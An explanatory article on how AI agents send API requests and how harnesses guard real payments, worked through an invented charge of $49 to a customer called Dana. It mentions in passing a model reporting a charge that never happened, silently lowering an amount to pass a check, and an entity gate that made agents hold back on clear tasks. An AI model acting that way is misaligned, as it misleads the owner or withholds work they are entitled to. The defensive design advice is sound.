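# How AI agents make API requests, and how payments and other real actions are kept safe

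## What an API request is and how an AI agent sends one

An application programming interface (API) is the set of requests that a service accepts from other programs. Payment processors, calendars, code repositories and weather services all have one. A program that pays an invoice through an API sends the payment company a short structured message and gets one back, instead of clicking through the web pages a person would use.

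AI agents mostly act on outside services in this second way. An agent consists of a language model, which takes in and produces text, and a harness, which is ordinary software that carries out some of what the model writes. An agent can use the harness to look up a price, send an email, charge a card or delete a database. The requests for these actions look much alike. A request to read a customer's record may differ from a request to charge her card by only one word and a line of data.

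In the example used from here on, the owner of a small business types an instruction to its bookkeeping agent, "Charge Dana $49 for invoice 1042". The payment service, its addresses and its identifiers are invented, but the messages have the form that real services use.

### The parts of a request and a reply

Web APIs run on HTTP, the protocol that browsers use to fetch pages. The current standard, *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke), defines a client as a program that opens a connection to send requests, and a server as a program that accepts connections and answers the requests. The same program can be a server on one connection and a client on another, as when it passes requests between two other programs.

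Before anyone can charge Dana, the agent needs the identifier under which the payment service stores her. A request for it looks like this:

```
GET /v1/customers?name=Dana&limit=5 HTTP/1.1
Host: api.payments.example
Authorization: Bearer ACCESS_TOKEN
Accept: application/json
```

The first word is the method, which is the kind of action requested. GET fetches something, and POST usually submits something for the service to act on. Most of the URL, the address of what is being requested, comes next. The full URL is `https://api.payments.example/v1/customers?name=Dana&limit=5`. The host name (`api.payments.example`) identifies the service, the path (`/v1/customers`) identifies a collection within it, and the query string after the question mark limits the request to at most five customers called Dana. A method and a URL path together identify an endpoint, which is one operation of the API.

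The remaining lines are headers, which carry information about the request. `Authorization` holds an access token, a secret string that the service accepts as proof of permission. `Accept` gives the client's preferred format for the response. This request has no body, the section after a blank line that holds any data a request submits.

The reply has a similar build:

```
HTTP/1.1 200 OK
Content-Type: application/json

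{
  "customers": [
    {"id": "cus_207", "name": "Dana Reyes", "card_on_file": true}
  ],
  "more_results": false
}
```

It opens with a status code, a three-digit number that gives the broad result; 200 means success. Headers follow, then the body.

The body is in JSON, the text format that most web APIs use for the data a request or reply carries (its payload). Braces enclose an object, which is a set of named values, and square brackets enclose a list. A value can be text in quotation marks, a number, true, false, null, or another object or list, so objects and lists can nest to any depth. JSON has no type for money or dates, so a service's documentation has to state, for example, whether an amount of 49 means dollars or cents.

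Fielding and colleagues explain that HTTP hides how a service works, so the standard can define the messages and their intent but not what happens behind the interface. HTTP also lets a server treat each request in isolation, without knowing the client's purpose. The payment service therefore receives the same message whether it comes from an accountant's program, an agent, or a thief who copied the token. Unless someone adds evidence to the request, nothing in it shows that the owner of the business wanted the charge.

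### From an instruction to a charge

A language model has no network connection of its own. To let it use the payment service, a developer gives the harness a tool, which consists of some code that can send a particular request and a description of that code for the model. The description includes a schema, a machine-readable statement of which fields the data may or must have and of what type:

```json
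{
  "name": "create_charge",
  "description": "Charge a customer's saved card for an invoice.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "customer": {"type": "string", "description": "Customer ID"},
      "amount": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 1,
                 "description": "Amount in cents"},
      "currency": {"type": "string", "enum": ["usd"]},
      "invoice": {"type": "string"}
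    },
    "required": ["customer", "amount", "currency", "invoice"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The harness places this description in the model's input together with the owner's instruction and the result of the customer search. The model then produces a tool call, a piece of structured text that names the operation and gives its arguments:

```json
{
  "name": "create_charge",
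  "arguments": {
    "customer": "cus_207",
    "amount": 4900,
    "currency": "usd",
    "invoice": "1042"
  }
}
```

At this point no money has moved. The tool call is text in the memory of the business's own computer, and the harness can still discard it. A careful harness first confirms that a tool called `create_charge` exists and that the arguments fit the schema: the amount is a whole number, no field is missing, no unknown field has crept in. It can then apply rules that a schema cannot express, for instance by looking up invoice 1042 in the accounts and comparing its customer and its total. (The ways in which a model gets such arguments wrong belong to the next section.)

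If the checks pass, the harness builds the HTTP request, adds the access token and sends it:

```
POST /v1/charges HTTP/1.1
Host: api.payments.example
Authorization: Bearer ACCESS_TOKEN
Content-Type: application/json

{"customer":"cus_207","amount":4900,"currency":"usd","invoice":"1042"}
```

The service charges the card and replies:

```
HTTP/1.1 201 Created
Content-Type: application/json

{"id":"ch_581","status":"succeeded","amount":4900,"currency":"usd",
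 "customer":"cus_207","invoice":"1042"}
```

The harness adds this reply to the model's input and runs the model again. The model then writes a message to the owner: "I charged Dana's card $49.00 for invoice 1042. The charge reference is ch_581." A model could write the same message after a failed request or no request at all, so the owner's evidence of payment is the service's record under `ch_581`.

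*A Framework for Testing and Adapting REST APIs as LLM Tools* (Bandlamudi, Chaudhuri and colleagues at IBM, 2025) describes the same loop for business software in general. The model outputs a JSON object with the tool's name and parameters. The tool's code puts each parameter in the path, query string or body of the request, and the reply goes back to the model, which writes an answer. The loop can run many times for one instruction. In Dana's case it ran twice, once to find her and once to charge her.

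In that framework, the code reads the access credentials from a configuration file and attaches them when it forms the request, so the model does not need to see them. This is a simple and effective precaution, because a model cannot copy a secret into an email or a log if the secret never appeared in its input. It does not prevent a wrong charge, though, because the harness will also attach a valid token to a mistaken request that passes its checks.

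### Three routes to the same request

The agent made the charge above in the simplest way, through a predefined tool whose code is part of the harness. The developer fixed the method and the URL in advance and left the model to supply four values. The harness can inspect those values, and it can also inspect the finished request because its own code wrote the request. The drawback is that someone has to write and maintain a tool for every endpoint the agent may use, and do it again for every different harness.

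The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, removes much of that repetition. A payment company, or anyone else, writes an MCP server, a program that offers tools in a common format. Any harness with an MCP client can connect to it. The client first sends a `tools/list` request and receives the name, description and input schema of each tool. When the model writes a tool call, the client passes it on in a `tools/call` request. Following the July 2026 version of the protocol, the charge to Dana would travel like this (the example omits a block of client details that every request must include):

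```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: mcp.payments.example
Content-Type: application/json
Mcp-Name: create_charge
Mcp-Method: tools/call
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28

{"jsonrpc":"2.0","id":7,"method":"tools/call",
 "params":{"name":"create_charge",
           "arguments":{"customer":"cus_207","amount":4900,
                        "currency":"usd","invoice":"1042"}}}
```

This message goes to the MCP server, which then acts as a client and sends the payment service a second request, the `POST /v1/charges` from the earlier example. The harness can check the tool's name and arguments, show them to the owner and refuse to pass them on, but it usually has no access to the second request. If the server's code assumed the amount was in dollars and multiplied it by 100, the harness would have approved 4900 cents ($49), but Dana would pay $4,900.

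Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), servers must validate all inputs and control access, while clients should ask the user to confirm sensitive operations, show the inputs before sending them and validate the results. In internet standards, "must" means a requirement and "should" a strong recommendation, so a harness can charge cards without showing anyone the amount and still conform to the protocol. The server also supplies the tool definitions, which may include notes on a tool's behaviour. Clients must treat those notes as untrusted unless they trust the server. The list of tools may also change, so a review at installation covers only the tools offered then.

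Two headers in the example, which give the method and the tool's name, are recent. According to the May 2026 release notes (Model Context Protocol, 2026), they let a gateway, a machine that a company's traffic passes through, sort requests by operation without reading the body. A business could then let its agents look up invoices but block every `create_charge` request. Servers reject requests whose headers and body don't match. The same release removed the session that clients had to open before calling a tool. Each call is now independent, and anything one step needs from another is passed as a visible argument, as `cus_207` is here.

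MCP has spread quickly. The July announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026) put downloads of its main development kits at nearly half a billion a month, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) counted over 950 servers in the directory for its Claude models. Both figures come from organisations with a stake in the protocol, and automated builds inflate download counts. The figures are reasonable evidence of developers' interest, but they don't reliably show how many real actions agents take through MCP.

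On the third route the model writes the request itself, as a program or as a command for the harness to run:

```
curl -X POST https://api.payments.example/v1/charges \
  -H "Authorization: Bearer $PAYMENTS_TOKEN" \
  -H "Content-Type: application/json" \
  -d '{"customer":"cus_207","amount":4900,"currency":"usd","invoice":"1042"}'
```

The command-line program `curl` sends whatever HTTP request its arguments describe, so an agent that can run commands can use any API whose documentation it can find, without anyone preparing a tool. But the harness then has no schema to check the agent's code against. It can search the code for a forbidden address, but there are many ways to write the same request. A script can assemble the URL from fragments, read the amount from a file, or send the charge in a loop. The script also has access to the token, so it can print the token as well as use it.

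Checks at the network are more dependable. The harness can run the code in a closed environment that can connect only to named hosts. If the traffic is encrypted, a simple filter can read the host name but not the method, path or amount, so it cannot tell a look-up from a charge at the same service. A proxy that decrypts the traffic can read the whole request. It can also insert the token, so the script never has to contain it. A developer who sets up such a proxy has rebuilt much of what a predefined tool already provides.

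| Route | What builds the request to the payment service | What the harness can check before sending |
|---|---|---|
| Predefined tool | Code in the harness | The tool's name, each argument and the finished request |
| MCP server | The MCP server | The tool's name and each argument, but seldom the finished request |
| Raw request | Code or a command that the model writes | The text of the code; the destination, with a network filter; the finished request, with a decrypting proxy |

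Based on the table, the predefined tool, or an MCP server whose code the business trusts, is the better choice for charging a card. Raw requests are suited to exploration with read-only credentials.

### OpenAPI, the standard description of a web API

A developer who writes `create_charge` by hand has to learn from the payment company's documentation which URL to use, which fields to send and where the token goes. Many companies also publish these facts in a form that programs can read. The usual form is OpenAPI, which Bandlamudi and colleagues call the industry standard for describing REST APIs. (REST is the common style of web API in which a URL names a thing, such as a customer, and the HTTP method gives the action on it.) An OpenAPI file lists the endpoints, their parameters and their likely replies. A shortened entry for the charge would be:

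```yaml
servers:
  - url: https://api.payments.example
paths:
  /v1/charges:
    post:
      operationId: create_charge
      summary: Charge a customer's saved card for an invoice
      security:
        - bearerAuth: []
      requestBody:
        required: true
        content:
          application/json:
            schema:
              $ref: "#/components/schemas/NewCharge"
      responses:
        "201":
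          description: The charge succeeded
```

Nearly everything in the tool's definition is already in this entry or the `NewCharge` schema it points to, so a program can generate the definition. Agarwal, Gupta and colleagues (2026), another group at IBM, describe the steps in *Automated Creation and Enrichment Framework for Improved Invocation of Enterprise APIs*. The operation's identifier becomes the tool's name. The path, query and body fields become its arguments, each with its type and whether it is required. The endpoint's description becomes the text the model reads, and the listed status codes become the possible results. At run time, the generated code puts each argument back where the API expects it and reads the credentials from a configuration file.

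Any detail missing from the description will also be missing from the converted tool. For example, if the file has a field named "amount" with no mention of cents, the tool argument will have no mention of cents either.

### How MCP servers wrap existing APIs

Most MCP servers are not generated from OpenAPI files, even though these files contain much of what a tool needs. *From REST to MCP* (Mastouri, Ksontini and colleagues, 2026) examined the code of 116 servers from the official catalogue as it stood in July 2025 and found generation from OpenAPI in about 4.5% of them.

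Instead, they found many simple, hand-written wrappers. Of the 114 servers whose tools they could list, 87 relied on the vendor's REST API for every tool and another 14 for some, together 88.6%. This share does not describe MCP servers in general, because the researchers kept only servers whose vendors publish a documented REST API. Like the harness in Dana's example, 80 of those 87 did little more than take the arguments, send the request, and return the reply. In most such cases, an agent that charges a card "through MCP" is using the vendor's existing API with one more program in between, so it still has that API's safeguards and any gaps in them.

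The wrappers usually expose only a small part of an API. Among 42 servers whose tools could be compared with an OpenAPI description, the median server covered 19% of the vendor's endpoints. Slack's API has over 200 methods, and its MCP server had 8 tools. Developers left out dangerous endpoints more often than harmless ones. Pooled across the APIs, tools covered about 19% of the endpoints that read data, 11% of those that create or change it and under 7% of those that delete it. These percentages are approximate because a language model did much of the matching, and it agreed exactly with human labels for 78% of tools in a test sample, but the ordering is plausible. About 74% of the REST-backed servers offered no setting for switching tools off. With those servers, an owner who wanted an agent only to read invoices would have to block the charging tool in the harness.

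To learn whether generation could work, Mastouri and colleagues wrote a program that turns each endpoint in an OpenAPI file into one tool, and ran it on 77 APIs. They then tried 2,190 of the resulting tools against the live services, counting a success only when the request went through and the intended effect followed. The tools worked in 76% of cases. Failures clustered, with 59 APIs passing every test and most of the other 18 failing on all or nearly all of theirs. The cause lay in the descriptions, which did not match what the services demanded:

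| Defect in the OpenAPI description | APIs affected | Sampled tools affected |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing account of how to authenticate | 8 | 416 |
| Incomplete or malformed base URL | 7 | 149 |
| Required header or token prefix not mentioned | 5 | 121 |
| Endpoint marked public although it needs a token | 2 | 24 |
| Wrong type for a parameter | 1 | 4 |

Some APIs had several defects at once. Stripe, a real payment company and the closest match to the service in the example, belonged to the first row, and all 151 of its sampled tools failed. After an automatic repair compared the file with Stripe's documentation and corrected the authentication entry, all 151 worked. Across the whole set, the repairs raised the success rate to 94.2%, but ten tools that had worked before stopped working. In two files, the language model that drafted the corrections found no real address in the documentation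 and filled in a placeholder.

These defects block faithful generation, but they cannot fully explain why so few developers attempt it, since three-quarters of the APIs gave no trouble. The number of tools is probably a second reason. One tool per endpoint yields 1,114 tools for GitHub, and Mastouri and colleagues cite earlier research which found that models choose less accurately as the list of tools grows. The 76% figure measures only whether requests work once the right tool has been chosen, because the testers told the model which tool to call and supplied valid values.

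## Turning an instruction into a correct request

In ordinary use, an agent has to choose the tool and supply the values itself, using the owner's instruction, "Charge Dana $49 for invoice 1042", and whatever it can look up.

### Three standards for a request

A request can meet three standards, each stricter than the last. It parses if a program can read its text as JSON, and a single missing brace makes it fail. It fits the schema if it has every required field, no unknown fields, and a value of the right type in each. It is correct if it does what the user meant.

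Each line below holds the arguments of one faulty call to `create_charge`:

```
{"customer":"cus_207","amount":4900,"currency":"usd","invoice":"1042","notify":true}
{"customer":"cus_207","amount":49,"currency":"usd","invoice":"1042"}
{"customer":"cus_318","amount":4900,"currency":"usd","invoice":"1042"}
```

In the top line, the model has invented a field, `notify`. The line parses, but the schema forbids unknown fields, so the harness refuses the call and no money moves. The middle line gives the amount as 49, but the service counts in cents, so Dana would pay 49 cents. The bottom line uses `cus_318`, which could belong to another customer called Dana, who would then pay for an invoice she never received. These last two calls pass every schema check, because 49 is a whole number above zero and `cus_318` is text. The payment service would carry out either one and report success.

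*CallNavi* (Song, Lothritz and colleagues, 2025), an early test, gave models 729 requests of the kind a bank's or an airline's chatbot receives, with up to 115 functions to choose from. GPT-4o, then a leading model, wrote readable JSON in 99% of cases, but it named the right functions and parameters in only 89% and also got every value right in only 71%. On the hardest requests, where one call needs the result of another, it got the functions, parameters and values all right in 39%.

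### How constrained decoding works

Software can guarantee the first two standards while the model is still writing. A language model produces its output one token at a time, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the software that runs the model picks one. Constrained decoding adds a checker to this loop. As Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, each step then goes like this:

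1. The software passes the text so far and the full list of tokens to the checker.
2. For each token, the checker works out whether the text would still satisfy the constraints with that token added.
3. The software sets the probability of every token that fails to zero, which engineers call masking.
4. It picks the next token from those that remain, and the loop starts again.

If the model gives token *j* the probability p_j, and m_j is 1 if the token is allowed and 0 if it is masked, its new probability is m_j p_j divided by the sum of m_k p_k over all tokens *k*.

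Suppose the model has written `{"customer":"cus_207",` and is about to name the next field. The endpoint permits four fields, and `customer` is already used. The probabilities are invented, and each field name counts as one token to keep the example short.

| Next token | Model's probability | Allowed | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| `description` | 0.45 | No, not a field of this endpoint | 0 |
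| `customer` | 0.05 | No, already used | 0 |
| `amount` | 0.30 | Yes | 0.60 |
| `currency` | 0.10 | Yes | 0.20 |
| `invoice` | 0.10 | Yes | 0.20 |

Without the mask, the model would most likely have invented a field, but the mask makes `amount` the most likely choice. After `"amount":` the checker allows only text that can begin a whole number, and after `"currency":` it allows only `"usd"`. It masks the closing brace until all four required fields are present. But 49 and 4900 are both whole numbers, so the mask leaves the choice between them to the model, and it accepts any text as a customer identifier.

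Masking can even cause the model to get the meaning wrong. If the owner had typed only "Charge Dana $49", the model would have to write an invoice number to complete the request, and it might make one up. *ExtractBench* (2026), a study of models that fill in large forms from documents, describes how a mask forces a struggling model to complete the whole structure when it could otherwise skip a field or write null. A developer can avoid this by allowing the model another output, such as a question to the owner.

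Commercial model providers offer constrained decoding as a "structured output" setting, usually by compiling the schema into a grammar in advance. According to *ExtractBench*, each provider supports only part of JSON Schema, and a schema with 369 fields produced no valid output. A rule such as `"minimum": 1` may be unsupported, so the harness should still check the finished call against the full schema. Constrained decoding may also hurt very small models. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) points out that a model with fewer than three billion parameters may need to write out its intermediate steps, and a rigid schema leaves little room for them.

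### Requests that the model writes from scratch

Constraints can prevent more errors when the model writes the whole HTTP request, because it can then get the URL wrong as well as the values. Maninger and colleagues measured this with WAPIIBench, a benchmark in which models complete JavaScript code that calls a web API. It has 395 synthetic tasks, one for each endpoint of four APIs (Asana, Google Calendar, Google Sheets and Slack). They added 28 tasks from real code on GitHub, covering 11 APIs. Their test program runs the code in a closed environment, records the request instead of sending it, and compares the URL, method and arguments with a reference solution.

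When 24 open models had to write the full request for the synthetic tasks without help, they got 13% right on average, and 31% of the endpoints they used did not exist. GPT-4o got 58% right. The study appeared in July 2026, but all its models date from 2024 or earlier, so its scores are weak evidence about current agents, and its comparison of remedies is more useful.

For constrained decoding, the researchers translated each API's OpenAPI file into rules that limit what the model can write next. Once the model has written the method, it can choose only URLs that accept that method. The URL then determines which parameters are allowed, and each parameter's name determines the type of its value. In Dana's case, a model that had begun a POST request could continue to `/v1/charges` but not to a nonexistent `/v1/pay`.

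The mask completely removed illegal URLs, methods and arguments for every model. This follows from how the mask works, so it should hold for newer models too, provided the OpenAPI file is accurate. If the file has the wrong base URL, as several did in the tests of generated tools, the mask will enforce the wrong URL.

With constraints, average correctness on the full synthetic task rose to 28%. The averages exclude models that produced no runnable code, so they cover slightly different sets of models. About 81% of the constrained outputs ran, so roughly half of all outputs were runnable and legal but still wrong. When models were given the right endpoint and had to write only the arguments, constraints raised correctness from 26% to 57%. On the 28 real tasks, models scored 47% without constraints, probably because their training data contained many similar calls. Constraints improved the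 average there too, but 6 of 23 models got worse at writing the full request.

The other remedy was retrieval, in which a search program finds the endpoints in the API's documentation that best match the task and adds their descriptions to the prompt before the model starts. The right endpoint was among the top five results 95% of the time. On the full synthetic task, retrieval raised correctness from 13% to 22% and cut invented endpoints by 82%. When the endpoint was already given, retrieval didn't help, because the models treated the documentation as a list of things to include. For example, every endpoint in Asana's API accepts an optional `opt_pretty` parameter, which makes replies easier for a person to read. It appeared in every retrieved description, and the models kept adding it to requests that didn't need it. That is harmless in Asana, but an unneeded `tip` or `discount` field in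 a payment API would change what the customer pays.

Combining retrieval with constraints gave the best single result on the full synthetic task, 67% for one model. When the endpoint was given, however, the combination did worse on average than constraints alone. Constraints alone look like the safer default for payments, where an extra field can cost money.

The wording of an API's documentation also affects accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues had a model write fuller descriptions and example values for the parameters of two business APIs, then tested three other models with the new text. The models generally filled in arguments more accurately, especially when they had examples. However, the smallest, an 8-billion-parameter model, was an exception when choosing among one API's many similar tools. It scored about five points higher on that task with the original short text.

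### Scores of older and newer models

*Live API-Bench* (Elder, Murthi and colleagues, 2025) turned 11 databases, and questions that people had written about them, into over 2,500 working tools, and tested models in three versions. In one, models had to chain together seven general tools for operations such as filtering and sorting, and the best model completed 7% of the tasks. The best score was 16% with a larger set of narrower tools, and 47% with a dedicated endpoint for each question, so that a single call was enough.

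When models could see each result before making the next call, the top score rose only to 50%. Part of the difficulty was the number of endpoints to choose from, and when the researchers removed 90% of them, the best agent reached 71%. The models date from 2024, and every request in the single-call version was a GET, so the test didn't cover charging cards or deleting files.

More recent figures come from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a benchmark that compares a model's tool calls with the expected ones. Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, ran 14 models, released between November 2024 and July 2026, on 309 tasks from its fourth version. Each model did the tasks twice, once with ordinary JSON tool calls and once by writing a Python script that called the same functions. A selection of the results:

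| Model | Correct with JSON tool calls | Correct with a script |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024 version) | 81.9% | 55.0% |
| GPT-5 | 71.5% | 76.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.2% | 82.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% | 87.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.5% | 86.1% |

With JSON calls, the 14 models scored between 66.7% and 86.4%. These scores are far above the WAPIIBench averages, but the tasks are easier because the model only has to name a function and give its arguments. Oddly, GPT-4o beat GPT-5.6 Sol by almost ten points with JSON calls. The margin of error is four to five points for each model, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With scripts, however, GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher, which suggests that the format of the answer accounts for much of the difference. The JSON result is therefore not enough to conclude that OpenAI's models have become worse at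 calling tools.

Benchmark scoring is also unreliable. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), three experts reviewed the full record of 496 tasks from four tool-calling benchmarks, including BFCL. They disagreed with the official verdict on 92 tasks (18.5%). Some benchmarks marked agents as failing when they had done the task in an unexpected way, and some marked agents as passing when they had not done it.

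Small choices in the scoring program can make it reject correct requests or accept wrong ones. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) reports that strict comparison marked ten harmless differences as failures, such as "TechCorp Inc" without its full stop. Patel and colleagues avoid this by ignoring punctuation and capital letters, but their program would then accept "USD" where a tool expects "usd". *TOUMAII* (2026), a collection of right and wrong tool calls, includes this mistake as one that a case-sensitive API would reject. If an amount were sent as text, ignoring punctuation would also make "49.00" equal to "4900".

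Scripts did better on long jobs. Claude Sonnet 5 began to drop JSON calls when a single step needed more than about 70, but its scripts covered all 100 in the largest test. A business that charges a hundred customers at the end of the month might therefore prefer a script, even though scripts are harder for a harness to check than tool calls. Patel and colleagues also found that scripts helped several models when one call depended on the result of another, but in those tests the models worked out the intermediate result from their own knowledge. A model can't work out `cus_207` that way, because only the payment service can supply it.

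### Valid calls with wrong values

Most of the remaining errors are in the argument values. *Agent Seer* (2026), which generates test scenarios for tools, classified the faulty arguments in its own output by main defect and found 223 records with inaccurate values and 11 with wrong parameter names.

Enforcing a schema does little to make a well-formed request correct. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested constrained decoding on Llama and Mistral models that already wrote well-formed tool calls every time, and their accuracy on BFCL, a tool-calling benchmark, changed by 0.0 percentage points. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), each of 21 models produced acceptable JSON more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right. Enforcing the schema on three of the models changed their value accuracy by between −0.7 and +3.3 points.

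Li (2026), in *When JSON Is Not Enough*, offers the closest parallel to a purchase. Li wrote 300 restaurant orders with known correct answers and had four open models turn each one into a structured order. The results with the schema enforced were:

| Model | Fits the schema | Fully correct | Accepts an order it should not |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 100% | 81.3% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 36.0% | 8.3% |
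| Qwen3 30B | 100% | 30.7% | 14.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 100% | 2.0% | 41.7% |

When asked for "Two vegan bowls, only one with avocado", Qwen3 ordered two bowls with avocado. It also accepted pineapple on a burger, which the menu did not offer, and cheese sauce for a customer who had ruled out dairy. Only 69% of Llama's orders fitted the schema when it was not enforced. Enforcing it raised that to 100%, but the share of correct orders rose by just four percentage points, which could be chance. The menu was tiny, the orders were artificial and the test left out the strongest commercial models, so the percentages don't predict how well models would do in a real restaurant. They do show that a model can still get orders wrong when all its orders fit the schema.

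Li advises checking each order against the catalogue and the safety rules, and refusing it if the check fails. For Dana's charge, the business's own accounts take the place of the catalogue.

### Errors of unit

Mistakes like 49 for 4900 are hard to notice because the number looks right. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) planted errors in partly finished solutions to math problems and had models continue them. Models often rechecked faulty arithmetic, but they tended to carry a change of unit through to the answer without comment. Some models did catch the change. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, noticed that a solution used 10,800 seconds where the problem called for 180 minutes. Many of the problems did not state which unit the answer needed, so the experiment probably overstates the weakness.

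A tool's developer can prevent unit errors by stating the unit where the model cannot miss it. *ReflectPO* (2026) gives the example of an agent that must set a budget of 20,000 Chinese yuan with a tool that takes US dollars. The agent reread the tool's parameters and found the correct amount, 2,857.14 dollars, but only because the parameters named the currency. For `create_charge`, the developer can rename `amount` to `amount_cents`. The description already says "Amount in cents", but the name also appears in the call, so anyone who later reads `"amount_cents": 49` in a log can see the mistake.

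Alternatively, the tool could take `"49.00"` as text, just as the owner wrote it, and ordinary code, rather than the model, could convert it to cents. Code does the conversion the same way every time, and the developer can test it before any customer is involved.

A more thorough change is to have the model supply less information. If the tool were `charge_invoice` and its only argument were `1042`, the code behind it would take the customer and the total from the accounts, and the model could not get either wrong. The owner's "$49" would still be a useful check, because a total of $94 in the accounts would mean that one of the two figures is wrong. This design is less flexible, since the agent could no longer take a part payment or charge for something without an invoice.

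### Errors of identity

People rarely use the identifiers that an API requires. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark built on the APIs of Box, Slack, Linear and a calendar service, has 224 tasks. In 147 of them, the agent has to look up or infer an important identifier that the instruction does not give. Each time, it could choose the wrong one, such as the ID of another person with the same name.

*Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (Suresh Babu and Indukuri, 2026) measured how often agents act on the wrong person or object. The researchers wrote 60 tasks involving emails, meetings, documents, customer accounts and support tickets, most of them with several plausible targets, and ran five models on each. The models never chose the wrong tool, but when they had to act without asking a question, they acted on the wrong target in 24 to 26% of runs. The rate was 20% where two people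 or things shared a name, and 90% or more where the right meeting depended on its date. About a third of the wrong actions came from requests so vague that the researchers counted any action as an error, so the overall rate partly reflects the ban on asking.

The remedy they tested is a gate between the choice of tool and the call. The gate collects every candidate that might match the name and gives each a score between 0 and 1 for how well it fits. It lets the call through only if the best score exceeds a threshold and also beats the runner-up by a set margin. Say the threshold is 0.8 and the margin 0.3. If the agent knows only the first name, Dana Reyes might score 0.55 and the other Dana 0.50, so the agent has to ask which one the owner means. (In the experiment, instructions in the prompt stood in for calculated scores.)

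With the gate, wrong-target actions fell to zero, but the agents completed only 26 to 32% of the tasks, compared with about 75% without it. Judging from the published rates, only about 8% of runs had a request that no lookup could settle, so in 60% of runs or more the agent held back even though its information pointed to a single right answer. An owner who had to answer that many questions would probably switch the gate off.

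A better first step is to look for a fact that shows which Dana the owner means. Here the owner gave the invoice number, so the harness's check against the accounts would reject a charge to anyone but `cus_207`. The agent would need to ask only if the instruction had no invoice number or the invoice had no customer on it. The question should then include details that tell the candidates apart, such as each Dana's surname and last purchase.

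### Range limits and dry runs

When a request has no invoice to compare it with, the harness can still check the amount against a range. If the business has never sent a bill under $5 or over $500, the harness can refuse any charge outside that range. This would stop the 49-cent charge, as well as a $4,900 charge by an agent that had converted to cents twice. It would not stop a charge of $94 instead of $49, so a range limit works best against errors of scale, which include most unit mistakes.

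If the harness refuses a request with a message that the amount must be at least 500 cents, the model may just send 500 without asking the user. Li recommends asking the user for clarification instead of letting software repair a safety-critical field, and the same should apply to an amount of money.

A dry run goes further, because it tests the effect of a request. The harness sends the request in a mode in which the service works out what it would do, reports it and changes nothing. For the mistaken amount, the reply might be:

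```json
{"dry_run": true, "would_charge": "Dana Reyes", "amount": "$0.49",
 "invoice": "1042", "invoice_total": "$49.00"}
```

The two amounts differ, and a few lines of code can detect that and stop the charge. Code, or a person who approves the details, is more reliable here than the model that made the mistake, since the model may read the reply with the same misunderstanding. Dry runs only work if the service offers them, and a developer should confirm that the test mode changes nothing before an agent relies on it. The result can also go out of date. If Dana pays by bank transfer a minute after the dry run, the real request will charge her for an invoice she has already settled.

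## Reading the reply: results, errors and hidden instructions

After the harness sends the charge, the agent has to work out what happened from the reply. The first digit of the status code shows the general outcome. Codes starting with 2, such as the 200 and 201 in the earlier examples, mean the service accepted the request. A 4xx code means it found a problem with the request or the client's permission, and a 5xx code means the service itself failed. The body contains the result, which may be incomplete, or the reason for the failure.

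### When a 2xx reply misleads

Some APIs return 200 for every request they can read and put any failure in the body:

```
HTTP/1.1 200 OK
Content-Type: application/json

{"ok":false,"error":{"code":"invoice_closed",
 "message":"Invoice 1042 was paid on 3 October."}}
```

A harness that checks only the status code would record a successful charge, and the model would send the owner a message that Dana had just paid. A similar problem occurs when one request bundles many actions. If the agent submits a hundred charges at once, the service may return a 200 because it worked through the list, even though it refused three of the charges. Ordinary code should count the results, because a model can easily skip an item in a long list.

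The code 202 means that the service has accepted a request but not finished it. Bank debits often work this way, since the customer's bank may take days to pay or refuse:

```
HTTP/1.1 202 Accepted
Content-Type: application/json

{"id":"ch_602","status":"pending","amount":4900,"currency":"usd",
 "customer":"cus_207","invoice":"1042"}
```

The agent should tell the owner that the payment is pending. The harness has to request `/v1/charges/ch_602` from time to time until the status changes, or wait for the service to send a notice. The harness should also store the identifier outside the conversation, because the agent may finish long before the bank decides.

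A reply may contain only part of a list. The search for Dana asked for at most five customers, and the reply ended with `"more_results": false`. If that value had been `true`, the right Dana could have been the sixth customer, who wasn't in the reply. Suppose the owner then asks how much money customers owe, and the service returns the first 100 of 240 unpaid invoices with a cursor, a marker for where the next page begins. An agent that adds up only that page leaves out 140 invoices, but its total looks normal. The harness can prevent this by fetching every page before it gives the model any results.

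An API reply can be longer than the model can take in. In the tests that Bandlamudi and colleagues ran on business software, a few cases failed because the reply exceeded one model's limit of 32,000 tokens, while a model with a limit of 128,000 had no such failures. A harness that shortens long replies to avoid this should add a note about what it removed. Otherwise the model receives a partial list with no sign that anything is missing.

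### Which errors to correct, report or wait out

When the service refuses a request outright, the right response depends on the reason:

| Reply | Usual meaning | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| 400 or 422 | The request is malformed or has an unacceptable value | Correct it and send it again |
| 401 | The access token is missing, invalid or expired | Stop and report |
| 403 | The service recognises the client but does not permit this request | Stop and report |
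| Declined card, often 402 | The customer's bank refused the payment | Stop and report |
| 429 | The client has sent too many requests | Wait, then send the same request |
| 503 with `Retry-After` | The service is temporarily unavailable | Wait, then send the same request |

When the model corrects a request, it should take the new value from the owner's instruction or the accounts, not simply send the smallest amount the service will accept. The harness should therefore check every corrected request against the accounts again, and stop after two or three attempts.

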